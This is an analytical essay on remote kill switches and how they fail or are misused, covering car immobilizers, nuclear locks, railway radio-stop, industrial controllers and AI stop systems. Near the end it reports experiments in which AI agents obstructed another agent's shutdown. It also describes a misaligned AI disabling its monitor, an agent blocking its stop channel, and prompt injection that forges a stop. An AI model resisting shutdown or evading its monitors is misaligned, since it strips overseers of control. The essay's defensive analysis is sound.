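# Kill switches as an attack surface and an instrument of misuse

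## What a remote stop is and how it can be misused

A remote stop is a way to halt, disable or cut off a system from a distance. Most people know it as a "kill switch", a name that covers a lender's lock on a car's starter, the command that wipes a stolen phone, and the mechanisms an AI company might use to shut down one of its own models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines an off-switch as a mechanism for the effective shutdown of a system, while Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article for businesses, includes any technical means of preventing access to a technology. The broader definition is more useful because it covers cases such as a hospital losing a system when the supplier closes its account, even though the supplier's servers are running normally.

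Whoever can trigger a remote stop can do damage with it. Different people may hold triggering authority, which is the right and the practical ability to order a stop, and restart authority, which is the same for bringing the stopped system back. A small case from 2010 shows what happens when someone has the ability without the right.

### The Texas Auto Center case

In early 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, began calling to say that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The dealership had fitted the cars with GPS devices that let it block the starter when buyers fell behind on their payments. Staff first suspected mechanical trouble. But they had noticed since mid-February that someone was altering the business records, and they then found that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the maker of the devices.

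Police traced the activity to the computer of Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom the dealership had fired, and arrested him on 17 March. According to the police account in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), Ramos-Lopez logged in with a former colleague's password and sent commands to more than 100 vehicles. That count includes cars whose horns were set off as well as cars whose starters were disabled, so the number that could not move may be smaller. Some owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost the pay. He was charged with felony breach of computer security. The press reports date from the days around the arrest and record no verdict, so this account relies on statements from the police, the dealership and the vendor.

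F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010) presents the vendor's side. James Krueger, president of Pay Technologies (PayTeck), which ran the disabling service, objected to the word "hacker" because Ramos-Lopez had the dealership's own login and password. Krueger also said this was the only breach of a system with hundreds of thousands of units in service. He had a product to defend, but his account of the method agrees with the police account, and neither describes anyone defeating the software's security.

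### The parts of a remote stop

A remote stop has six parts, all of which were present in Austin: a decision, a command, a channel, a device that acts, a stopped condition and a restart.

The decision is somebody's judgement that the system should stop. At the dealership, it was normally based on the payment records. A decision fails when nobody notices the problem or when the information behind it is wrong. An intruder can manipulate the decision by changing that information, without touching the stop itself. Someone was changing customers' names in the dealership's files, and an honest employee relying on those files could have locked the wrong person's car.

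The command turns the decision into an instruction that the system will accept. Here, sending it took a login and a few clicks on a website. The command can't be sent if the person with the password is away, and anyone else who has the password can send it under that person's name. The service checked only that the login was valid, so it could not detect that the person using it no longer worked there.

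PayTeck's website sent commands to the car over a wireless pager or cellular network. A car out of coverage would not receive a stop command and would still start. An attacker who could send false messages over this channel would not need a password, and one who could block it could keep a genuine stop command from arriving. There is no sign that Ramos-Lopez did either.

The device at the far end, in this case a unit wired to the starter, carries out the command. A faulty unit might ignore a command or block the starter without one. The unit is also in the possession of the person it is meant to control. Mondaq's article makes the same point about software on a customer's machines, where a remote shutdown works only as long as the user does not tamper with the device to prevent it.

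The effects of stopping a car remotely depend on where it is, which is easy to overlook because a stopped car seems to be simply "off". A car that will not start causes different problems in a home driveway than in a car park at work, and the sender of the command may not know where the car is. Some owners disconnected the battery to silence their horns, which also left the car unable to start.

After a remote stop, someone has to undo it. PayTeck first changed all the passwords, since an intruder with a working one could have locked the cars again, and then gave the dealership a list of actions to reverse each shut-off and horn command. Only the dealership and its vendor could restart the cars, and until they understood what had happened, the most an owner could do was call a tow truck. Someone who gains control of the restart, or withholds it, can prolong the stop.

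### Missed and wrongful stops

These failures lead to missed stops and wrongful stops. A missed stop is one that was needed but did not happen, either because nobody ordered it or because the order failed. A wrongful stop is one that happened but should not have.

Missed stops get most of the attention in writing about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the simple advice to "switch it off" assumes that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. These assumptions can hold for one model on known machines, but they are less likely to hold once the model's output has gone elsewhere. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an AI system has sent a payment instruction to another system, and halting the sender may not cancel the payment.

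Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports on a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, *The Law of Stop*, which collected 1,400 AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. Roughly 80% of those, or about 970, had no usable stop, and in four out of five such cases Perez found that the missing element was legal rather than technical. The 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong. The split between legal and technical causes is more informative. It suggests that many stops fail before anyone tries to use a switch, because nobody has clear authority to order one.

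AI systems may also resist a shutdown. The same article describes an experiment in which Amelie Knecht and three co-authors put 17 models into situations where one agent could obstruct the shutdown of another. Agents did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The experiment used controlled environments and does not show that deployed systems would resist a real shutdown.

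Wrongful stops have four causes.

- Accident: an authorised person sends the wrong command, or a fault produces a stop that nobody ordered.
- Forgery: someone with no triggering authority sends a signal that the system accepts as genuine. The result is a forged stop.
- Insider abuse: someone exploits access that came with a job, for a purpose the organisation never approved.
- Coercion: someone who does hold the authority orders a stop to put pressure on the party that depends on the system. The result is a coercive cutoff.

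The Austin case has features of both forgery and insider abuse. It looks like forgery because Ramos-Lopez had no right to send anything after the dealership fired him, and he used another person's name. But he could do it only because he had worked there, and Krueger called it an "inside invasion". Insider abuse is the better label, because the weakness lay in how the dealership handled its staff's access. *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, describes a more recent case of the same kind. Maxwell Schultz retaliated for his dismissal, using another employee's account to mask his intrusion and causing more than $860,000 in losses. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 and received 24 months in prison.

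The labels matter because the causes differ in what can be detected. A forged command does not come from its apparent sender, but in an accident or a coercive cutoff the sender is who they claim to be and the command is valid.

### The forms a stop takes for an AI system

People use the phrase "AI kill switch" for at least five different things. These differ in who controls them and in how much one command halts, which can be an account, a capability, a site, a model or a whole fleet.

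The most direct remote stop ends inference, the process of running a trained model to produce output, which the company running the model controls. OpenAI announced such a system, Control Room, in November 2026, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A research job registers with a central service and receives an identifier tied to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends that identifier to the inference engine, the software and hardware on which the model runs, and the engine checks with the central service whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system has the service mark the identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the next request. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model.

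This system has the same parts as the one in Austin. A person or a monitor makes the decision, the command is a termination request, the channel is the engine's check with the service, and the engine is the device that acts. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that up to 35 seconds can pass between the instruction and the end of output, because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. This delay is measured from when the instruction arrives, so it excludes any time spent noticing the problem. Control Room covers OpenAI's research work, and the company has separate means of taking down the models it serves to customers.

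Control Room can also stop all work without any decision to do so. If the service fails, whether through a fault or an attacker's interference, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. This protects against missed stops, but it also means that an attacker who brought down the service would stop every job that depends on it without forging a command. How often Control Room halts harmless work is unknown outside OpenAI, which has published no figures on terminations or false alerts, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

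A provider can also close an account or cut a group of customers off from its data centre, while the model keeps running for everyone else. Mondaq's article calls disconnection the simplest means available, since third-party data centres host nearly all AI systems. The provider also controls this kind of stop, though a government may force it to act, as when a US order in 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all users.

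The usual way to stop an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions, is to revoke its permissions. The business that deploys the agent generally controls this stop. TechTarget describes measures ranging from a quarantine that suspends one session to a hard stop that cuts the agent's connections and revokes its keys. Some, called circuit breakers, trip automatically when the agent exceeds a limit on spending or request rate. TechTarget acknowledges that fast containment can disrupt legitimate work. Control is less clear when the agent comes inside software bought from a vendor, and IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should then stop it.

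Cutting the power or the network is cruder, and it falls to whoever operates the data centre or the connection. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may need to break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, since halting an agent's own processes may not be enough. Cutting the power is hard because, as the Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out, AI systems run across many data centres, which have backup systems to preserve the work when something goes down.

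The fifth form, disabling the chips, is still mostly a proposal, as are the arrangements for who would control it. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* summarises an earlier scheme in which a regulator could shut AI chips down remotely. In one variant, each chip would carry a licence that the regulator must renew periodically, so a chip could stop working simply because its licence was not renewed. The article also raises the concern that hackers would want such a switch and that repressive governments might use it against projects they dislike. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI work, and treats control over chips as the main way to do it. However, it rates the readiness of controls built into the hardware as low,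 which on its scale means that not even working prototypes exist. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has nevertheless called for kill switches in the hardware. He argues in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* that software safety measures assume the hardware will work as it should.

### The problem

Making a stop easier to trigger reduces missed stops but increases wrongful ones. Krueger said that some dealers using PayTeck put one person in charge of the system, while others gave the login to hundreds of employees. As an invented example, suppose that each login holder is unreachable one time in five when a stop is needed, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the login in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder, a fifth of the necessary stops are missed and the yearly chance of abuse is 0.1%. With 300 holders, someone can almost always send the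 command, but the chance of at least one abuse in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Automatic triggers involve a similar tradeoff, because a monitor that reacts to weaker signs of trouble will catch more real trouble but also halt more harmless work. The harm from these errors grows with the number of people who depend on the system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a stop on a widely used model could disrupt businesses overnight, and could do economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards.

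## Setting the requirement: stop when ordered, never otherwise

The US nuclear weapons programme faced the same tradeoff decades before AI companies did. After the Second World War, policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' safety systems, describes this requirement on its page about its documentary *Always/Never*. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) about civilian control of these weapons, called it the always/never dilemma.

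The requirement is a dilemma because a measure that helps one half of it can weaken the other. Feaver's (2017) statement to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of letting lower-ranking officers launch. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused or disobedient officer could start a war. Feaver also warns against weapons that "fail impotent", or can't be used when needed, because an enemy who expected this would have a reason to strike first.

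The equivalent requirement for a remote stop is that the system stops when someone with triggering authority orders it to, and never otherwise. Both a missed stop and a wrongful stop violate this requirement.

### What each safeguard cost

In late 1960, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos Laboratory visited an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs, with a young US soldier on guard. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs to disable them. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) takes the story from Agnew's recollection.

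The Kennedy administration feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, and it halted nuclear deployments to NATO allies until it had plans for a lock. In *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The locks, called permissive action links (PALs), keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

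Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that such a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

- stop a lone psychotic individual
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control
- prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would do the first and deter unauthorised use in a crisis, but he did not think they could fully achieve the last.

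PALs made "always" harder to guarantee, since a weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from headquarters. Wiesner considered this manageable because headquarters had to send a launch order anyway. However, Blair (2014), in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes declassified studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Wiesner's fallback was to release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which he acknowledged would return the weapons to the level of readiness and control they had before the locks. This would most likely happen in a crisis, when the risk of unauthorised use was also highest.

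The two-person rule guards against a single person acting alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task in a "no-lone zone". Both must have passed a reliability programme and be able to notice a wrong act promptly. Every post therefore needs two qualified people, and the absence of one can delay a legitimate order. The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon.

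Strong links and weak links protect against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that designers enclose the parts needed for a detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray energy. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier needs a gate. The strong link is that gate, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after receiving a signal pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails in a fire before the strong link or the barrier does.

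Most strong links allow only one try, and an incorrect pattern locks them. A melted weak link stays broken. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as improving safety without compromising reliability, which is fair for normal conditions. But the designers deliberately gave up the "always" requirement in serious accidents to protect the "never" requirement.

### The Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the intercontinental missile based in U.S. silos. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

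Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, told McNamara otherwise. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) says that the missiles had locks, but Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated them, had set every digit to zero. By his account, SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks getting in the way of a wartime order. Crews following the launch checklist even had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

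After the press picked up the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded with quotations from the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual gave eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. SAC's official history for 1977 described a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order. The history is the strongest evidence because it shows that crews had held the code until then, whatever its digits were. The Air Force's denial concerned the digits. Blair selected the quotations himself, but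 he gave page references, and he makes a convincing case that crews needed no outside code before 1977, which matters more than what the digits were.

The change followed from SAC's plan to save money by employing fewer crew members. They would have to work more frequent shifts, so SAC decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep. According to Blair, crews had already been doing this in breach of the two-person rule. Once SAC permitted it, a single person might be awake at the controls, so SAC needed a real lock to compensate.

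Feaver calls this kind of problem the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior officials restrict the people below them, the more reason those people have to find workarounds, which the officials may never hear about. McNamara's missiles had the required hardware, so the lesson for anyone buying or auditing a remote stop is to check how staff use it in practice.

### How a stop differs from a launch

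The nuclear preference for "never" does not automatically carry over to AI systems, because stopping an AI system by mistake generally does less damage than launching a missile by mistake. A launched missile cannot be called back, whereas an operator can usually restart a system after a wrongful stop. The harm done in the meantime may still be permanent, for instance if a patient misses urgent treatment.

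Which error is worse depends on what the system does. If an AI model is breaking into other companies' computers, a missed stop lets the damage continue and may let the model spread to places where no later command can reach it. Wrongly stopping the same model in a laboratory would delay some research. A wrongful stop may be the worse error for an AI system that runs a city's traffic lights, because at rush hour it could cause crashes and hold up ambulances, while many of the system's ordinary faults would affect only one junction.

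This affects which nuclear safeguards are worth copying. Requiring a code or a second approver for the stop command makes wrongful stops less likely but missed stops more likely. That may suit the traffic system, but for the dangerous model it would protect against wrongful stops, which are the less serious error.

Staff running an AI system also face different pressures from staff in nuclear command. Blair told Burr that US nuclear command had leaned "much more strongly toward always", because the people in charge cared most about being able to launch. Those in charge of an AI system usually care most about keeping it running. Every wrongful stop disrupts their work, and they may never see an emergency that requires stopping the system. If they look for workarounds, they will probably weaken the stop itself, for example by raising the threshold on a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

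### Two figures to specify

"Always" and "never" are too absolute to test. In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for US nuclear weapons, expressed "never" as numerical limits. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation could not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in each accident.

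A remote stop needs a number for each half of its requirement:

- **Missed stops per demand:** the share of occasions when the system should stop but does not do so within a set time.
- **Wrongful stops per year:** the expected number of stops each year that should not have happened.

The units differ because a stop can be missed only when someone needs it, while a wrongful stop can happen on any day.

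In an invented example, a laboratory testing a model that might copy itself elsewhere could allow one missed stop in 1,000 demands and accept 12 wrongful stops a year. A hospital whose AI system assigns beds and schedules surgery could allow one missed stop in 50, because staff can overrule individual decisions. It might require fewer than one wrongful stop in ten years, because suddenly losing the whole system would affect every patient.

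The first figure has to cover the whole path from the problem to the halt. If a monitor detects 99% of emergencies and the command gets through 99% of the time, the chance of a missed stop is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. A supplier who quotes only the switch's reliability leaves out about half of that risk. The figure also depends on the time limit. OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to act, so some of its stops could count as missed under a ten-second limit.

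Wolfgang says that a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than anyone would ever make. Sandia's solution was to put two independent barriers in series, each with a failure chance of at most one in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. Stops are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 100 demands, an operator needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure, which many operators could do by rehearsing on copies of the system. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 tests.

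These figures describe faults and accidents. Someone who has learned to forge a stop command may succeed every time, so a failure rate measured in ordinary tests does not apply to deliberate attacks. Wiesner's list is a better model here than Walske's numbers. Alongside the two figures, a specification should name the people the stop must withstand, such as a dismissed employee with a working password or a foreign intelligence service. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), the current policy on nuclear weapon safety, covers unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". It also forbids making a decision about safety, security or control without considering its effect on the other two.

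### False alarms and automatic triggers

A trigger that seems very accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it fires if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a system has one real emergency in a century. Its monitor detects 99% of emergencies and has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. Over the century's roughly 36,500 days, the monitor will raise about 37 false alarms for each true one, so the chance that a given alarm is real is less than 3%.

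The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

| Real emergencies per century | Share detected | False-alarm chance per day | False alarms per century | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.1% | 36.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 36.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 36.5 | 0.4 |

The ratio depends mostly on how often the monitor raises false alarms and how common emergencies are, and better detection barely changes it. The last row is important for AI because nobody knows how common emergencies are with new models. If a dangerous model causes one emergency a year, nearly three out of four of the same monitor's alarms are real.

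A ratio of 37 to one does not rule out an automatic trigger. It means one wrongful stop every two or three years, which a research laboratory could easily tolerate if each stop lost an afternoon's work, though a hospital might not tolerate it at all. The decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a break-even calculation can compare them. The number of systems also matters, because 1,000 sites with this monitor would together have about one false alarm a day.

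Requiring two monitors to agree is one way to reduce false alarms. It applies Sandia's idea of independent barriers to a trigger. If each monitor has the accuracy in the example and they err independently, the chance of a false stop falls to one in a million per day, or about one false stop in 2,700 years. But the share of emergencies missed rises from 1% to about 2%. The same tradeoff arises when several people must approve a stop. The main weakness is that the monitors may not err independently. For example, two monitors that read the same faulty log will probably be wrong together.

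Another way is to have a person confirm each alarm. Feaver argues that people in nuclear command create risks but can also catch mistakes, and that the best reforms give them more time to think. He says every generation of leaders has understood that removing people from the launch sequence would be foolhardy. With a stop, though, the system keeps running while the person thinks. The person may also have learned to distrust the monitor. In a 40-year career, an operator in the example would see about 15 false alarms and, more likely than not, no real emergency.

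A practical compromise is to let the monitor make small stops automatically, such as suspending one task, and leave halting a whole model or fleet to a person. A small stop does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the person time to investigate. It helps only if it contains the problem, so a model that has already spread to other machines would need a wider stop.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work around the world. They ask how to balance false positives against false negatives but leave the question open. They note that false alarms could be harmful, but believe that pressing the switch too late could mean human extinction, which would justify accepting many wrongful stops. They also propose several levels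 of intervention. Each level would need its own figures for false positives and false negatives, because a false alarm that pauses one project does far less harm than one that halts AI work everywhere.

Their research agenda also covers how to secure the switch against unauthorised authorities, human hackers and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems. Such an AI could, for example, wrongfully shut down the system monitoring it, so that a necessary stop is missed. Automatic triggers make these attacks easier, because an attacker who can imitate the signs of an emergency does not need to forge a command. The monitor sends a genuine stop order in response to the false evidence, and the attacker decides how often that happens.

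## Protecting the stop signal from forgery and jamming

A stop command is easiest to forge when the signal carries no proof of who sent it, because anyone who transmits it can then stop the device. The best-documented cases are from railways.

### Trains that brake for anyone

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop, in which a signal over the analogue railway radio triggers the emergency brakes of trains up to several kilometres away. Late on Friday 25 August 2023, someone sent stop signals near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, and broadcast the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin between the signals. About 20 trains stopped, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. Traffic resumed two and a half hours later, at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations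 causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More forged stops followed that weekend. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) puts the total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions. Another 25 trains had stopped by 1 p.m. on the following Tuesday, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

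Police arrested two men in Białystok on the Sunday, one of them a serving police officer. The charges concern three signals sent in the north-east that morning and do not establish who stopped the trains near Szczecin. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that the Polish security website Niebezpiecznik refused to call any of this hacking. The signal is neither encrypted nor authenticated, and the instructions for producing it are public. Cylus, a rail security company, told Industrial Cyber that the specification was public so that different equipment could work together, and that the designers of older rail systems did not see a stopped train as a concern. They had worked on the requirement that the signal always stop a train when it should, but neglected the requirement that it never do so otherwise.

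The stoppage near Szczecin lasted far longer than the quarter of an hour or so that Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track operator PKP PLK, gave as the longest delay such misuse causes to passenger trains. He also said that it never affects safety. In April 2025, however, Poland's internal security agency announced the arrest of a man whom it accuses of stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław over more than a year, at the risk of a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). Merchel's claim that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous incidents is more credible. Switching it off would end the forged stops, which an industry group put at several hundred a year, but would also mean that some trains were not stopped in real emergencies.

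The railway's quickest remedy was to restart trains faster after false alarms. Merchel said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that when an alarm comes in, the dispatcher and driver check with each other whether it is genuine, and if it is not, the train moves off within minutes. This limits the harm from forged signals but does not make them harder to send. Staff who have cleared dozens of false alarms may also clear a real one too quickly.

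Replacing the signal takes much longer. Merchel promised in 2023 to speed up the change to digital radio sets, which would cost about 200 million złoty, most of it paid by the train companies. In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK planned to begin studying a signal that would be harder to imitate, and that the analogue system could be switched off completely only once GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways, was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). GSM-R covered under 10% of Polish lines in December 2025 and was forecast to be finished in 2030, according to TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025).

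American freight trains have a similar weakness. According to SecurityWeek, a device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on this link (CVE-2025-1727). According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, the protocol relies on a checksum, which can detect a garbled message but cannot verify who sent it. An attacker could therefore send commands that stop the train suddenly or make the brakes fail. CISA knew of no public exploitation. It also classed the weakness as not remotely exploitable, so an attacker would have to be within radio range.

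The railways have known about this flaw for a long time, if the dates in Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw* are correct. The news aggregator reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, first reported the flaw in 2012, and that the Association of American Railroads intends to roll out a replacement by 2027. CISA's advisory confirms that new equipment is coming but gives neither date. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the weakness is in the protocol that all the manufacturers share.

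Changing the signal is hard on both railways because the devices on the trains must recognize the new one, and many companies own those devices. Authentication is therefore much cheaper to require before the devices are bought than to add later. A digital signature can prove who sent a command, and a freshness check can reject a recording of an old one.

### Cranes and safety controllers

Missing authentication can also defeat a legitimate stop command. *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) examined the handheld controllers that workers use to operate cranes and other heavy machines. The researchers, who worked for the security company Trend Micro, covered equipment from seven vendors, including controllers for drills and mining machinery (Trend Micro, 2019). They described five classes of attack: replaying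 recorded commands, injecting new ones, abusing the emergency stop, pairing the machine with an attacker's controller, and reprogramming the controller.

Trend Micro's *Demonstrating Command Injection and E-Stop Abuse Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* shows that an attacker can keep a machine out of action for as long as they keep abusing its emergency stop. The researchers could also switch a machine on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop, according to a passage quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Hacking Construction Cranes* (2019). This is more alarming, because a worker who has pressed the button may walk under the load, believing that the crane can't move. The restart command therefore needs at least as much protection as the stop. The researchers blamed decades-old proprietary radio protocols whose designers had focused on safety at the expense of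 security.

Attackers can also trip a stop by mistake. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut down a process when it becomes dangerous, for example because the pressure is too high. The intruders installed software, later named Triton, that could have kept the controllers from acting in an emergency. Instead it caused a fault, and the controllers shut the refinery down twice, according to a US indictment made public in 2022.

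FireEye, the security company that investigated, explained the shutdown in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). The controllers have redundant processors that check one another's code, and when the check failed, the controllers went into a safe state and stopped the process. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had not meant to cause the shutdown and were still developing the ability to cause physical damage.

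The intruders were preparing a missed stop but caused wrongful ones, which exposed them, though the refinery lost production. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that the first shutdown had passed for an ordinary equipment fault, so the intruders kept their access until the second. An operator should find out why a system stopped before restarting it, even when the stop looks like a nuisance. The same design also helps an attacker who only wants disruption and doesn't mind being noticed, since corrupting the controllers is enough to stop the plant.

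### What silence should mean

The refinery's controllers stopped when they detected a fault in themselves. A remotely controlled device also needs a rule for what to do when it receives no signal, because an attacker may be jamming the channel. Authentication does not protect against jamming, which works without the device accepting any message. A jammer can stop the system if the rule is to stop when the signal is lost, and can prevent a stop if the rule is to continue.

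Radio-stop follows the second rule. A train that receives no alarm keeps going, so jamming the radio could block a genuine alarm. By contrast, losing the GSM-R connection triggers emergency braking, Piotr Combik of CISO #Poland, an association of security officers, told Industrial Cyber in 2023. He warned that an attack on GSM-R could affect many more trains than a forged radio-stop, because one control point serves a much larger area.

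On the evening of 23 June 2026, GSM-R failed across Germany and all trains stopped for about two hours, with those under way held at the nearest station, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). No evidence of a cyberattack had emerged when SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) appeared the next day. A jammer beside the track would affect only nearby trains, so the outage is better evidence about attacks on the core of the network than about jamming. Still, Poland is replacing a signal that is easy to forge with a network whose failure can stop far more trains at once.

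The choice of default depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a stop is needed during a given silence, *M* the harm from missing that stop, and *W* the harm from stopping without need. Stopping does less harm on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If one silence in 100 hides a real need to stop, silence should mean stop only when a missed stop is more than 99 times as harmful as a wrongful one. An operator can estimate this probability, *p*, from past faults, but the estimate doesn't account for deliberate jamming. An attacker who wants to keep the system running will jam the channel exactly when a stop is needed, which pushes *p* towards one. One who wants disruption will jam it on ordinary days, and if silence means stop, the system will stop every time. The operator therefore has to decide which attacker is more likely and which could do more damage.

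A system that loses contact with its stop control should halt if running without supervision could do grave or permanent harm and it can stop safely, as when a laboratory tests a model that might copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI chose this default for Control Room, whose engines refuse all requests if the central service fails. A system should keep running if stopping is itself dangerous or another safeguard remains. A Polish train without working radio-stop, for example, still has a driver and trackside signals. Hospital staff can overrule the system that assigns beds, and they would be worse off if a cut cable shut it down.

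An AI agent may be able to interfere with its own stop channel. An agent that can change network settings could block stop messages, which is enough to keep it running if it shuts down only when it receives one. If it must instead keep receiving messages to continue running, it has to leave the channel open or forge those messages, and signing them makes forgery much harder.

Where silence means stop, the operator also has to choose how much silence to tolerate. Suppose a system expects a message every ten seconds confirming that it may continue, and the network loses one message in 100 at random. At 8,640 messages a day, a system that stopped at the first loss would stop about 86 times a day. Waiting for three losses in a row would reduce this to about three times a year, and waiting for four would reduce it to about once in 32 years, but the system could then take up to 40 seconds to stop.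 Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true figures would be worse. A longer wait does little against a jammer, who only has to transmit for longer, though this gives the police more time to locate the transmitter.

### Text that halts an AI agent

An AI agent's stop signal can be ordinary text. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages or tool results in one stream. Labels separate the parts, and developers train models to give less weight to text from web pages, but the model still has to work out from the text which instructions to follow. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

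Most of the research concerns attackers who redirect an agent, for example to leak its user's data. Planted text can also make the agent give up. It may imitate an order from the developer, or make the task look illegal so that the model's safety training leads it to refuse. Suppose a shopping agent comparing kettles reads a customer review with such text and abandons the purchase. The reviewer had no authority to stop the agent, so this is a forged stop. As with radio-stop, the receiver acted without checking who had sent the signal.

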